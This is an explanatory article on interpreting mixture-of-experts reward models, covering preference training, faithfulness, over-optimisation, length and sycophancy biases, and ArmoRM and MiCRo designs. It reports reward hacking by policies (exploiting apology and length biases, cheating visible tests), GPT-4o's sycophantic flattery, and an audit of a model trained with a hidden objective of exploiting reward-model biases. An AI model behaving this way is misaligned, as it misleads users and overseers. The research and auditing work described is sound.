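# Explaining Mixture-of-Experts Reward Models by the Contributions of Their Experts

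## What does it mean to explain a reward model's score?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score or reward. Developers train it to predict which responses people prefer, then use its scores in place of people's judgements to train a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the release of ChatGPT made it famous. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and optimise the language model by sampling responses and rating them with the reward model. Today RLHF is one part of a longer training process. Another part, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, covers tasks such as mathematics, where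 a program can check the answer. Developers use reward models mostly where no such check exists, for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

Some reward models compute the score as a weighted sum over several smaller scoring components, called experts, which researchers can inspect separately. What counts as an explanation of the score depends on how the model is trained to produce it.

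### From preference pairs to a policy

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a human annotator has chosen and the other rejected. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected such pairs for its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors worked as labelers, ranking between four and nine responses to each of the 33,000 prompts in the reward model's training set. The researchers took every pair from each ranking, so nine responses gave 36 pairs, and fitted a reward model to the pairs. Then they gave the language model random customer prompts, scored each response with the reward model, and adjusted the language model towards responses that scored well, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. Researchers call the language model in this role the policy.

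The link between people's choices and the scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every item has a hidden strength, a positive number p, and that a judge picks item i over item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Reward models use the same formula with each strength written as an exponential, p = e^r, where r is the score. Dividing top and bottom by the chosen response's strength gives

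P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = r(chosen) − r(rejected).

The right-hand side is the logistic function, and the difference inside it is the reward gap. For a gap of 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 / 1.37 is about 0.73, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first response is about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of −1 gives 27%. Training adjusts the network until the formula assigns high probability to the choices that people made.

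People would disagree fairly often about two responses whose scores differ by 1. That gap corresponds to about 73% of people preferring the higher-scoring response, so two people picked at random would agree only about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). The InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. For two people to agree that often, about 84% of people must favour the same response, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.6. Real pairs vary in how contested they are, so this comparison is only rough.

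### Why only differences count

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score does not change any preference probability. Scores of 3.2 and 2.2 give the same preference probability as scores of 103.2 and 102.2.

The constant may even change from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on training a policy from preference pairs without a separate reward model, calls two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. It proves that equivalent reward functions give the same preference probabilities and lead to the same optimal policy. The preference probabilities match because they depend only on the difference between two responses' rewards, so the constant cancels. When training includes the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the optimal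 policy's probability for a response is the starting model's probability times e^(r/β), divided by the sum of that product over all possible responses. Here r is the response's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Adding an amount f to every reward for one prompt multiplies both the product and the sum by e^(f/β), which cancels.

This training doesn't determine where zero lies on the score scale. The InstructGPT researchers had to set it by hand, shifting the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0. We therefore usually can't give a good explanation of why a response got 3.2, because part of that number reflects a zero point that training left open, but we can explain why the response beat another one. The same reasoning rules out some explanations. If two answers are equally polite, and politeness adds 0.8 to each score, then politeness doesn't explain why one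 scored higher, however much the model rewards it in general.

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces an exception, a reward model called ArmoRM that first learns to predict absolute ratings on 19 named objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Where annotators rated helpfulness from 1 to 5, a prediction of 4 is meaningful without comparing the response to another. But the part of ArmoRM that combines the 19 predictions into one score learns from preference pairs, so training again shapes how two responses' final scores compare, rather than what either score means alone.

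### Backbone, heads, experts and router

An ordinary reward model is a language model, called the backbone, with a linear head added. The backbone converts the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. The linear head multiplies each number by a learned coefficient and adds up the results to get the score. An engineer can read every coefficient and still not know what in the text produced the score, which is why Wang and colleagues call such models black boxes in the ArmoRM paper.

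A mixture-of-experts reward model puts several heads on the same backbone. In the version that Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, study, the backbone is frozen, meaning that training leaves it unchanged, and each expert is one linear head with its own score for the response. A further small network, the router (or gate), takes the prompt as input and produces the routing weights: one share per expert, each between 0 and 1, all summing to 1. The final score is

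r(x, y) = Σₖ weightₖ(x) · scoreₖ(x, y),

where x is the prompt, y the response, and the sum runs over the experts k. The weights depend on the prompt alone, so both responses in a pair get the same ones.

One prompt in that study is a question about whether there is a real reason to crack garlic ten minutes before cooking. The router gave a weight of 0.877 to an expert that the researchers labelled "cooking" and 0.123 to one labelled "academic". Suppose, with invented scores, that the cooking expert gives answer A 2.0 and answer B 1.0, while the academic expert gives A 0.5 and B 1.5. Then A's total is 0.877 × 2.0 + 0.123 × 0.5, or about 1.82, and B's is about 1.06. The reward gap is about 0.75, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts into a 68% probability that a person prefers A. The academic expert scored B higher, but its weight was too small to put B ahead.

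### What one may want explained

The ArmoRM paper gives a hypothetical example of a useful explanation. Suppose a reward model gives a response a high score, with 40% of the score coming from the response's helpfulness and 60% from its length. A developer who sees this breakdown knows that the model may have verbosity bias, meaning that it rewards answers for being long. If the model is also adjustable, or "steerable" in Wang and colleagues' term, the developer can base the score entirely on helpfulness.

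Since only differences between scores matter, the example works better with a pair of responses. Suppose response A scores 1 point higher than response B, with helpfulness contributing 0.4 of the gap and length 0.6. Without the length part, the gap would be 0.4, and the probability that A is preferred would fall from 73% to about 60%. Percentages of the gap become awkward when the parts have opposite signs. If length contributed 1.6 and helpfulness −0.6, the gap would again be 1, but length would account for an odd 160% of it. The signed amounts show more clearly that B would have won on helpfulness alone.

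The example looks complete because it accounts for one verdict, uses components whose jobs seem clear, and names each component after a property of the text. An explanation of a real model can do one of these without the others, so it helps to consider them separately.

**An explanation can be limited to one pair of answers.** It might explain why the reward model scored answer A about garlic higher than answer B. A good explanation of this kind has to hold only for this prompt and these two answers.

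**The general role of one component.** A researcher may want to know what an expert does across thousands of prompts. *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) gives one-line descriptions of this for all 20 experts of a model trained on Reddit data, such as "Legal advice questions answered with statute citations and actionable steps" and "Blunt, sardonic humor rather than polite, measured replies". Such a description cannot by itself explain a particular score, since the expert may have had almost no weight on that prompt. The descriptions also do not always distinguish the experts. In a second model, trained on a different dataset, three of the 20 have the identical description, "Exact adherence to output-format constraints". The researchers caution that their tests cannot establish that an expert's description is complete or the only correct one.

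**The property of the text that earns reward** is what the developer in the example wanted to find, and it may be spread over many components. In ArmoRM, most of the named objectives correlated so strongly with verbosity that the researchers subtracted a verbosity term from each of them. Before that correction, a long answer could score higher on objectives such as helpfulness because of its length. A breakdown by component would have shown a large share for helpfulness without showing that length was the cause.

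### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, the terms most later work uses. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can therefore be convincing but wrong about the model. A system trained to imitate human-written explanations will tend to produce plausible ones, but nothing in its training makes them faithful. The paper illustrates the danger with a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible-sounding explanation unrelated to how the model made that prediction.

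They draw some rules for testing from this. People's ratings of an explanation measure only its plausibility, because anyone who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model. Builders who call a model "inherently interpretable" must test that claim like any other. Faithfulness comes in degrees, since every explanation simplifies the model and will fail on some input.

Their second rule applies directly to mixture-of-experts reward models, whose weights and scores are visible. The model computes its score as a weighted sum of its experts' scores, so splitting the score by expert is arithmetically correct, but the label someone gives an expert can still be wrong. "The cooking expert supplied most of the gap" may be right about which expert contributed most and mistaken about what that expert responds to.

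More recent definitions tie faithfulness to prediction. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two stricter conditions. The amounts an explanation assigns must predict, within a stated tolerance, the effect of intervening on the model or its input, and training must have prepared the model for that kind of intervention. In the pair above, the claim that length supplied 0.6 of the gap predicts that trimming the padding from A until it is as long as B will reduce the gap from 1 to about 0.4. If the gap stays near 1, the explanation was unfaithful, even if it sounded sensible. The second condition matters because cutting A off mid-sentence would also shorten it, but the broken ending might itself lower the score.

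A test of faithfulness must also ask the observer to predict the model's output rather than the correct answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would do better at their task with this tool because they would learn when to distrust the model, but the highlights would reflect nothing of how the model works. No single test is generally accepted. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that existing tests rest on different assumptions, that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models, and that validation remains an open problem.

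### Reward hacking

Length is also the standard illustration of reward hacking, which happens when a policy gains high reward through properties that the designers did not want to reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It distinguishes the true reward, which expresses what the designers want, from a proxy, the imperfect reward used in training. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that the term also covers cases without a learned reward model, such as a coding system that exploits the visible tests.

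*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem in learned reward models to compression. People care about truthfulness, tone, safety and much else, but a reward model has to express all of it in one number. Very different responses, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument, can then get the same score. Surface features that correlated with human approval in the training data, such as length or agreement with the user, can raise the score without improving quality, and they are easier for a policy to produce than better reasoning.

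Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They show that, when every possible randomised policy is allowed, this holds only if one of the two reward functions is constant, and a policy cannot learn anything from a constant reward. Designers therefore cannot expect to rule out hacking by specifying the reward more carefully. They can still try to find out which unwanted properties raise a particular reward model's scores. A developer who learned that length accounted for more than half of most winning margins could correct for it before training a policy.

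## Why does it matter what a reward model rewards?

A reward model that slightly overrates apologies or long answers would do little harm if people used it only to compare finished texts. It can do more harm when used to train a policy, because the policy keeps producing new responses and shifts towards those that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) explains that even if a reward model is accurate on average over the comparisons in its data, optimisation can still concentrate on the responses that it overrates most. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy persistently exploited this to gain reward, and the training run collapsed.

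### Over-optimisation

Raising a proxy's score beyond some point can lower the quality that the proxy was meant to measure. Researchers call this over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how it develops. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used the labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. When they optimised against each proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

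They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Two formulas fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of responses has moved from the starting model's. The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how fast it reverses. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25 (invented values), the peak would be at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses, and the gold score there would be 1. Picking the best of 60,000 would give d ≈ 3.16 and a gold score of about 0.66, a loss of about a third of the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the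 best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000.

It isn't obvious why the gold score falls rather than levels off. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, optimisation would partly select responses that scored well by chance, but the gold score would keep rising. The researchers concluded that either the noise didn't meet those conditions or something other than noise was involved. A systematic preference, such as the one for apologies, would be an error of the second kind.

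Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Penalizing drift from the starting model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their training settings. Because the gold model defines quality, the experiment cannot detect faults in the gold model itself.

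*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) later found the same pattern with larger models, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies built from models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Its formula also accounts for how much preference data the proxy learned from, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studied generative reward models, which are language models that write out a verdict, sometimes after reasoning. One policy was trained against a specially trained judge that reasoned first. Its chess-style Elo rating from a gold evaluator reached 803 and then dropped to 501. At that point in training, a policy trained against an off-the-shelf judge was rated 542, so the specially trained judge had gone from producing a clearly better policy to producing a slightly worse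 one. When the judges answered without reasoning, the policy from the specially trained judge stayed ahead throughout.

### Length bias

Length is a well-studied example of a preference that can dominate training. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained policies on WebGPT (questions with human preferences), Stack (technical questions with upvotes as preferences) and RLCD (dialogues with automatically generated preferences). Responses grew longer on all three datasets. On WebGPT, the average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens (the word pieces a language model reads and writes).

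To separate length from other improvements, the researchers sorted responses by length into groups 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each group. Total reward on WebGPT rose by 0.82, but the average rise within groups was only 0.02, or about 2% of the total. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit. The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT responses from before and after training had similar lengths. A second run, held closer to the starting model, gave 15%.

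Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close a response came to a target length. Simulated annotators built from OpenAI models compared the trained policies' responses with those of the starting model.

| Dataset | Win rate with the learned reward model | Win rate with the length-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% |
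| RLCD | 63% | 64% |

The researchers acknowledge that their simulated annotators may favour long answers too, but that cannot be the whole explanation. Choosing the longest of eight responses from the starting model produced longer WebGPT answers than length-only training did, yet those answers won only 48% of comparisons. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by describing more. Longer answers can be more informative, but a developer who saw only the win rates would have credited the learned reward model with improvements that rewarding length alone could produce.

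The researchers traced most of the effect to the reward models. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and answer length was 0.72. When they balanced the preference data so that longer answers were not preferred more often, the new reward model picked the preferred answer 52.6% of the time, down from 61.5% and barely better than guessing.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Over-optimisation experiments usually use one reward model, while commercial training combines several reward signals. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes what happened when the company changed its combination. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on 25 April 2025. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions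 late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

This can happen without any single component getting worse. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the user-feedback signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the frank answer wins by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it loses by 0.2. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account gives no real ones. The company also calls its explanation an early assessment and names other possible contributors, including fresher data and changes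 to how the model used memory. The episode was not a controlled test, so it is only suggestive evidence about the balance of rewards.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation used for release decisions measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to release the update based on the positive results.

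### Where learned reward models stand in 2026

Much of today's reinforcement learning doesn't use a learned preference model. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls training on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards a standard stage. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a rubric as splitting quality into explicit criteria. A language model judges the criteria one by one, and a formula combines the results into a single reward.

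Developers differ over how to score answers to tasks that have no simple check. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek's model series, describes dropping conventional reward models that output a single number. DeepSeek instead trains the policy itself to act as a generative judge guided by rubrics, and uses only a small set of human annotations. NVIDIA still trains on human preferences in one stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), but its reward model is generative and compares responses in pairs. NVIDIA also adjusts the reward for length and adds a bonus for concise answers of sufficient quality.

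The language model in *GLM-5* (2026) learns from a mixture of fixed rules, generative judges and what the report calls outcome reward models. According to the report, outcome reward models give steadier signals and make training efficient, but policies exploit their superficial patterns more easily. Generative judges resist this better, but their scores are noisier. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an earlier report from NVIDIA, cites work in which generative reward models generalised better than Bradley–Terry ones. Generative reward models can still be exploited, as the fall from 803 to 501 showed.

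Reward models that output a single number, the kind that a mixture of experts extends, are therefore one tool among several. Learned judgements of quality remain important in all three developers' training, and in each case a policy can gain reward by exploiting mistakes in those judgements.

A reward model's learned preference for apologies has no corresponding line of code, so someone has to infer it from scores, from the policy's behaviour or from the reward model's internal computation. By contrast, a coding policy might cheat on a coded test by making its program return the expected answers for the visible test cases without solving the task. An engineer can find that loophole by reading the tests and the program, and can close it by adding hidden tests.

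### Biases measured in current reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for such preferences in five openly available reward models. Four were recent, high-performing models, and the fifth was an older one built on DeBERTa, a smaller language model. In a test of sycophancy, the researchers kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. Ideally, a reward model would always favour the suggestion when it was right and never when it was wrong.

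| Reward model | Favours a wrong suggestion | Favours a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

Even on questions that the reward models could answer, AllenAI-Llama-8B switched to a false answer more often than not when the user suggested it.

Another test put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before an answer. Adding this hedge to correct answers reduced the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. Training a policy on such scores rewards it for sounding certain when it is wrong.

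Length bias has changed direction in some newer models. Fein and colleagues took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model expand them to about 477 words. The DeBERTa model favoured the longer versions. Several recent models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, favoured the shorter versions and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. A developer who assumed that reward models always favour length would have corrected these models in the wrong direction.

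The researchers also found that scores depended on where the correct option appeared in a list and on how closely a response resembled the style of particular language models. The correlation with style was weak on average, at about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

Most of these tests used questions with known answers, which are easier to score than advice or essays. They also measured the reward models without training policies on them, so they cannot show how much of each bias would reach a policy. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) did train a policy, a small Llama model, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. With no correction, the policy's expressed confidence and factual accuracy stayed at their starting levels. When they added a length penalty, answers became shorter as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and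 less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change.

This result suggests that a reward model's biases do not always pass directly into the policy. Skywork-Llama-8B's preference for direct answers produced no visible overconfidence until the length penalty reduced the reward for long answers. The way the model scores hedging may explain why the penalty had this effect, although the experiment did not isolate that cause.

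### Could developers find these faults without looking inside?

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well investigators could discover that a language model was exploiting reward-model biases. They taught the model that reward models have 52 supposed biases, largely invented, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to exploit most of them. The model also exploited biases left out of that training, which suggested that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly.

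Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three uncovered it, using methods that included searching the training data, probing the model in conversation, and applying sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's internal activations as a few active features. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find the objective. The exercise shows that greater access helps, but the successful teams had the training data as well as the model's weights, so their success cannot be attributed to interpretability alone. The teams also examined the policy after training, when the reward had already shaped it.

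Developers routinely test reward models on benchmarks that count how often the model ranks a better response above a worse one. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared such scores with the results of training policies. Among nine strong reward models well matched to the policy, benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, yet the trained policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. These similar policy scores may not mean that the choice among good reward models hardly matters, because they are averages over broad tests. Such tests can miss specific faults, as OpenAI's favorable evaluations of GPT-4o did.

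*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, found that benchmark rankings only loosely matched the results of policy training. The rank correlations for three benchmarks were 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect match. Skywork-Llama-8B led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when Fein and colleagues tested it, but still favoured 31% of users' wrong suggestions.

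Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed test set can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias to another feature or lowers true quality, even if the evaluator knows the true reward. They also prove that evaluators can tell these outcomes apart by examining the trained policy's own responses and tracking several features at once. This supports testing from the outside if developers know which features to track. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk.

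*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used the gold-and-proxy design and found that combining several reward models can reduce over-optimisation. An ensemble works best when its members make different mistakes. All five models that Fein and colleagues tested scored direct wrong answers above hedged ones, so averaging them would probably not remove that preference.

Fresh human judgements can correct mistakes that every existing reward model shares. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues report that repeatedly retraining reward models on updated feedback slows over-optimisation, though each round helps less than the last. The quality of that feedback matters too. OpenAI thinks that using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the GPT-4o update probably made the model's sycophancy worse.

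## How is a mixture-of-experts reward model built and trained?

Splitting a score by expert is useful only if the experts have learned different things, which depends on how developers train them. Developers can train each expert to predict a named rating, such as helpfulness. Alternatively, they can train all the experts together on ordinary preference pairs, but researchers then have to find out what each one does.

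### Experts in language models and in reward models

"Mixture of experts" more often refers to a design for large language models in which each expert is a block of computation inside a layer of the network. For each token, a router in the layer picks a few blocks to run, so developers can build a larger model without running all of it every time. Each block outputs a list of numbers that later layers process further, so the model's final answer is not a simple sum of the blocks' contributions.

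A reward model's experts usually sit on top of the finished backbone, and the router weights them once per prompt rather than once per token. The final score is a weighted sum of the experts' scores, so anyone with access to the model can calculate how much each expert contributed. The backbone could itself be a mixture-of-experts language model, and the reward model would then contain both kinds of expert.

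*PrefMoE* (2026) describes a reward model that places its experts elsewhere, at the point where the network combines different types of input. The model rates sequences of states and actions instead of text. Each expert has its own attention parameters, and a router weights the experts once per sequence.

### Named experts: ArmoRM

Turning ratings into preference pairs loses information. If annotators rate two answers 5 and 1, the resulting pair is the same as if they had rated them 3 and 2. In the ArmoRM paper, Wang and colleagues therefore trained the experts on the ratings themselves.

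The researchers collected 19 kinds of rating from eight datasets. Five came from HelpSteer, which rates helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Five more came from UltraFeedback, including truthfulness and honesty. Another five concerned computer code, one recorded whether a response was safe, and three measured overall quality. The researchers kept HelpSteer's helpfulness rating separate from UltraFeedback's. About 200 human annotators produced the HelpSteer ratings, while GPT-4 produced the UltraFeedback ratings under different instructions. The name of an ArmoRM expert therefore refers to what particular judges meant by that word.

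The backbone was a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters that several of the same researchers, working with others, had already trained as an ordinary reward model. Wang and colleagues left it unchanged and fitted one linear head to each kind of rating by regression. For a response y to a prompt x, the loss is

loss = Σₖ (predicted ratingₖ(x, y) − actual ratingₖ(x, y))².

The datasets used different scales, so the researchers converted every rating to a number between 0 and 1. No response had all 19 ratings, so they left the missing ones out of the sum. Because they trained only the linear heads, they could run the backbone once, save its outputs, and fit the heads on a CPU.

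The next stage turns 19 predictions into one score. Fixed weights would be too rigid, the researchers argue, because safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and much less when it asks for help with mathematics. They added a gate that sets the 19 weights from the backbone's representation of the prompt. They then froze the heads as well as the backbone and trained the gate on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss:

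loss = −log σ(β · (score of chosen − score of rejected)).

Here σ is the logistic function, and each score is the weighted sum of the 19 predictions after the correction for length. Training adjusts the multiplier β along with the gate. Without β, the preference probability could not exceed 73%, because the ratings lie between 0 and 1 and a weighted average of them could differ by at most 1 between two responses. With β at its starting value of 100, a difference of 0.02 is scaled up to 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%.

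In 2024, ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, an early benchmark for reward models. The ordinary reward model that supplied its backbone scored 83.6, and a reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. Most of ArmoRM's gain came from reasoning and difficult chat questions, while its score on ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9. ArmoRM was also trained on additional data, so the comparison does not show how much the gate helped.

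The main advantage of this design is that developers know what they trained each expert to predict. The drawback is that someone must supply the ratings, and a preference that nobody thought to rate has no expert of its own. For example, none of the 19 objectives is about apologies, so if annotators rated apologetic answers as more helpful, that preference would be hidden inside the helpfulness expert.

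### Unnamed experts: MiCRo

In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) learn the experts from preference pairs, so they don't need ratings. They assume that annotators belong to several hidden groups, each with its own reward function. Suppose half of all annotators choose a poetic answer over a plain one 90% of the time, and the other half do so 10% of the time. A single reward model can do no better than predict 50% for everyone, whereas a model given each annotator's group could predict 90% for the first half and 10% for the second.

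Shen and colleagues prove that a single Bradley–Terry model has a minimum error in such cases, however flexible the network, and that this minimum rises as the groups disagree more. Their proof measures the error against a predictor that is given the group. A router that receives only the prompt also lacks this information, although it can learn how common each group is for a given kind of question. MiCRo therefore has a second stage that adjusts the router using a description of what the user wants.

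The first stage trains several linear heads and a small router on top of a frozen reward model with 3 billion parameters. To see what the heads had learned, the researchers tested each one on RPR, a dataset in which the preferred answer depends on a stated criterion. The table shows how often three of the ten heads each picked the better answer by that criterion.

| | Clarity | Creativity | Scientific rigour | Factual accuracy |
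|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-head model | 47% | 68% | 33% | 42% |
| MiCRo head 1 | 9% | 86% | 13% | 8% |
| MiCRo head 4 | 100% | 33% | 95% | 96% |
| MiCRo head 9 | 92% | 46% | 89% | 87% |

Head 1 picked the clearer answer in only 9% of pairs, and head 4 had nearly the opposite preferences. However, the full results suggest that ten heads had learned only about three patterns. Six of them resembled head 1, and three, including head 4, formed a second cluster. The test was small, with 53 pairs for clarity.

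The training data probably helped the heads separate. Shen and colleagues built the pairs from judgements on individual criteria and removed those on which all the criteria agreed. The same two answers could then appear several times with opposite labels, and no single head can fit both labels. Ordinary preference data contains fewer such explicit contradictions.

Unnamed experts can learn preferences that no rating scheme includes, but nobody knows in advance which preferences they will learn. Shen and colleagues warn that some heads may encode harmful preferences and recommend checking them against safety data before use.

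### A loss that treats experts separately

MiCRo's loss for one preference pair is

loss = −log Σₖ weightₖ(x) · σ(differenceₖ),

where differenceₖ is expert k's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. Each expert's difference first becomes a probability, and the router's weights then average those probabilities. A more obvious choice would be to average the scores first, as ArmoRM's loss does:

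loss = −log σ(Σₖ weightₖ(x) · differenceₖ).

*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* uses MiCRo's loss because it encourages experts to behave differently. This expert-level loss gives each expert its own training signal, whereas a loss on the averaged score gives every active expert the same one.

In an example with invented numbers, two experts, A and B, each have a weight of 0.5. Expert A scores the chosen response 1 point higher than the rejected one, and expert B scores it 3 points lower. The averaged difference is −1, so the model wrongly prefers the rejected response. When the loss is computed on the averaged score, its slope with respect to each expert's difference is about 0.37 in magnitude, so training pushes both differences up equally.

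Under the expert-level loss, the slope for each expert is its share of the averaged probability multiplied by its remaining error. Expert A gives the chosen response a probability of 0.73 and expert B gives it 0.05, so A supplies 94% of the average and B supplies 6%. The slope is about 0.25 for A (0.94 × 0.27) and about 0.06 for B (0.06 × 0.95). Training therefore improves A on this pair and changes B little, so B can fit other pairs. It also moves the router's weights for such prompts towards 94% and 6%.

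This mechanism works only when the experts' probabilities differ. If every expert gives the same probability, each one's share of the average equals its routing weight, and the loss produces no change in the router. A set of near-identical experts with near-equal weights can therefore persist through training.

During training, the loss averages the experts' probabilities, but in use, the sparse model's final reward averages their scores. In the example, the averaged probability is 39%, while the averaged score corresponds to a probability of 27%. The two figures get closer as the router concentrates its weight on one expert.

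### Three penalties

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether the architecture or the training makes experts nearly identical. They kept MiCRo's architecture, backbone and loss, added three penalties, and called the result a sparse MoE reward model.

**Local sparsity** makes the router concentrate on few experts for each prompt. The penalty is the average over prompts of

H(weights) / log K, where H(weights) = −Σₖ weightₖ · log weightₖ

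and K is the number of experts. H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is spread. Dividing by log K makes the result 1 when all the experts have equal weight and 0 when one expert has all of it. For the garlic question, with weights of 0.877 and 0.123 among five experts, the value is about 0.23.

The router could satisfy this penalty by sending every prompt to the same expert. **Global balance** works against that. It first averages the weights over a batch of prompts and then rewards high entropy in the average:

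penalty = −H(average weights in the batch) / log K.

If five prompts each go entirely to a different expert, the sparsity value is 0 and the entropy of the average is 1, the best possible value for each.

**Expert diversity** concerns the scores instead of the weights. For every pair of experts, it takes the correlation between their score differences across a batch, squares it, and averages the results:

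penalty = 2 / (K(K − 1)) · Σ corr(differenceᵢ, differenceⱼ)², summed over all pairs i < j.

Squaring makes the penalty also apply to two experts that always disagree, since one expert's preference still predicts the other's. The penalty is zero only when their score differences are unrelated.

Training minimises the preference loss plus the three penalties, with coefficients in most experiments of 0.5 for sparsity, 0.5 for balance and 2 for diversity. MiCRo also has a routing penalty, but it encourages equal weights on every prompt to prevent one expert from dominating, which is the opposite of local sparsity. Global balance prevents the same problem while still allowing each prompt to rely mainly on one expert.

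### Recovering four hidden categories

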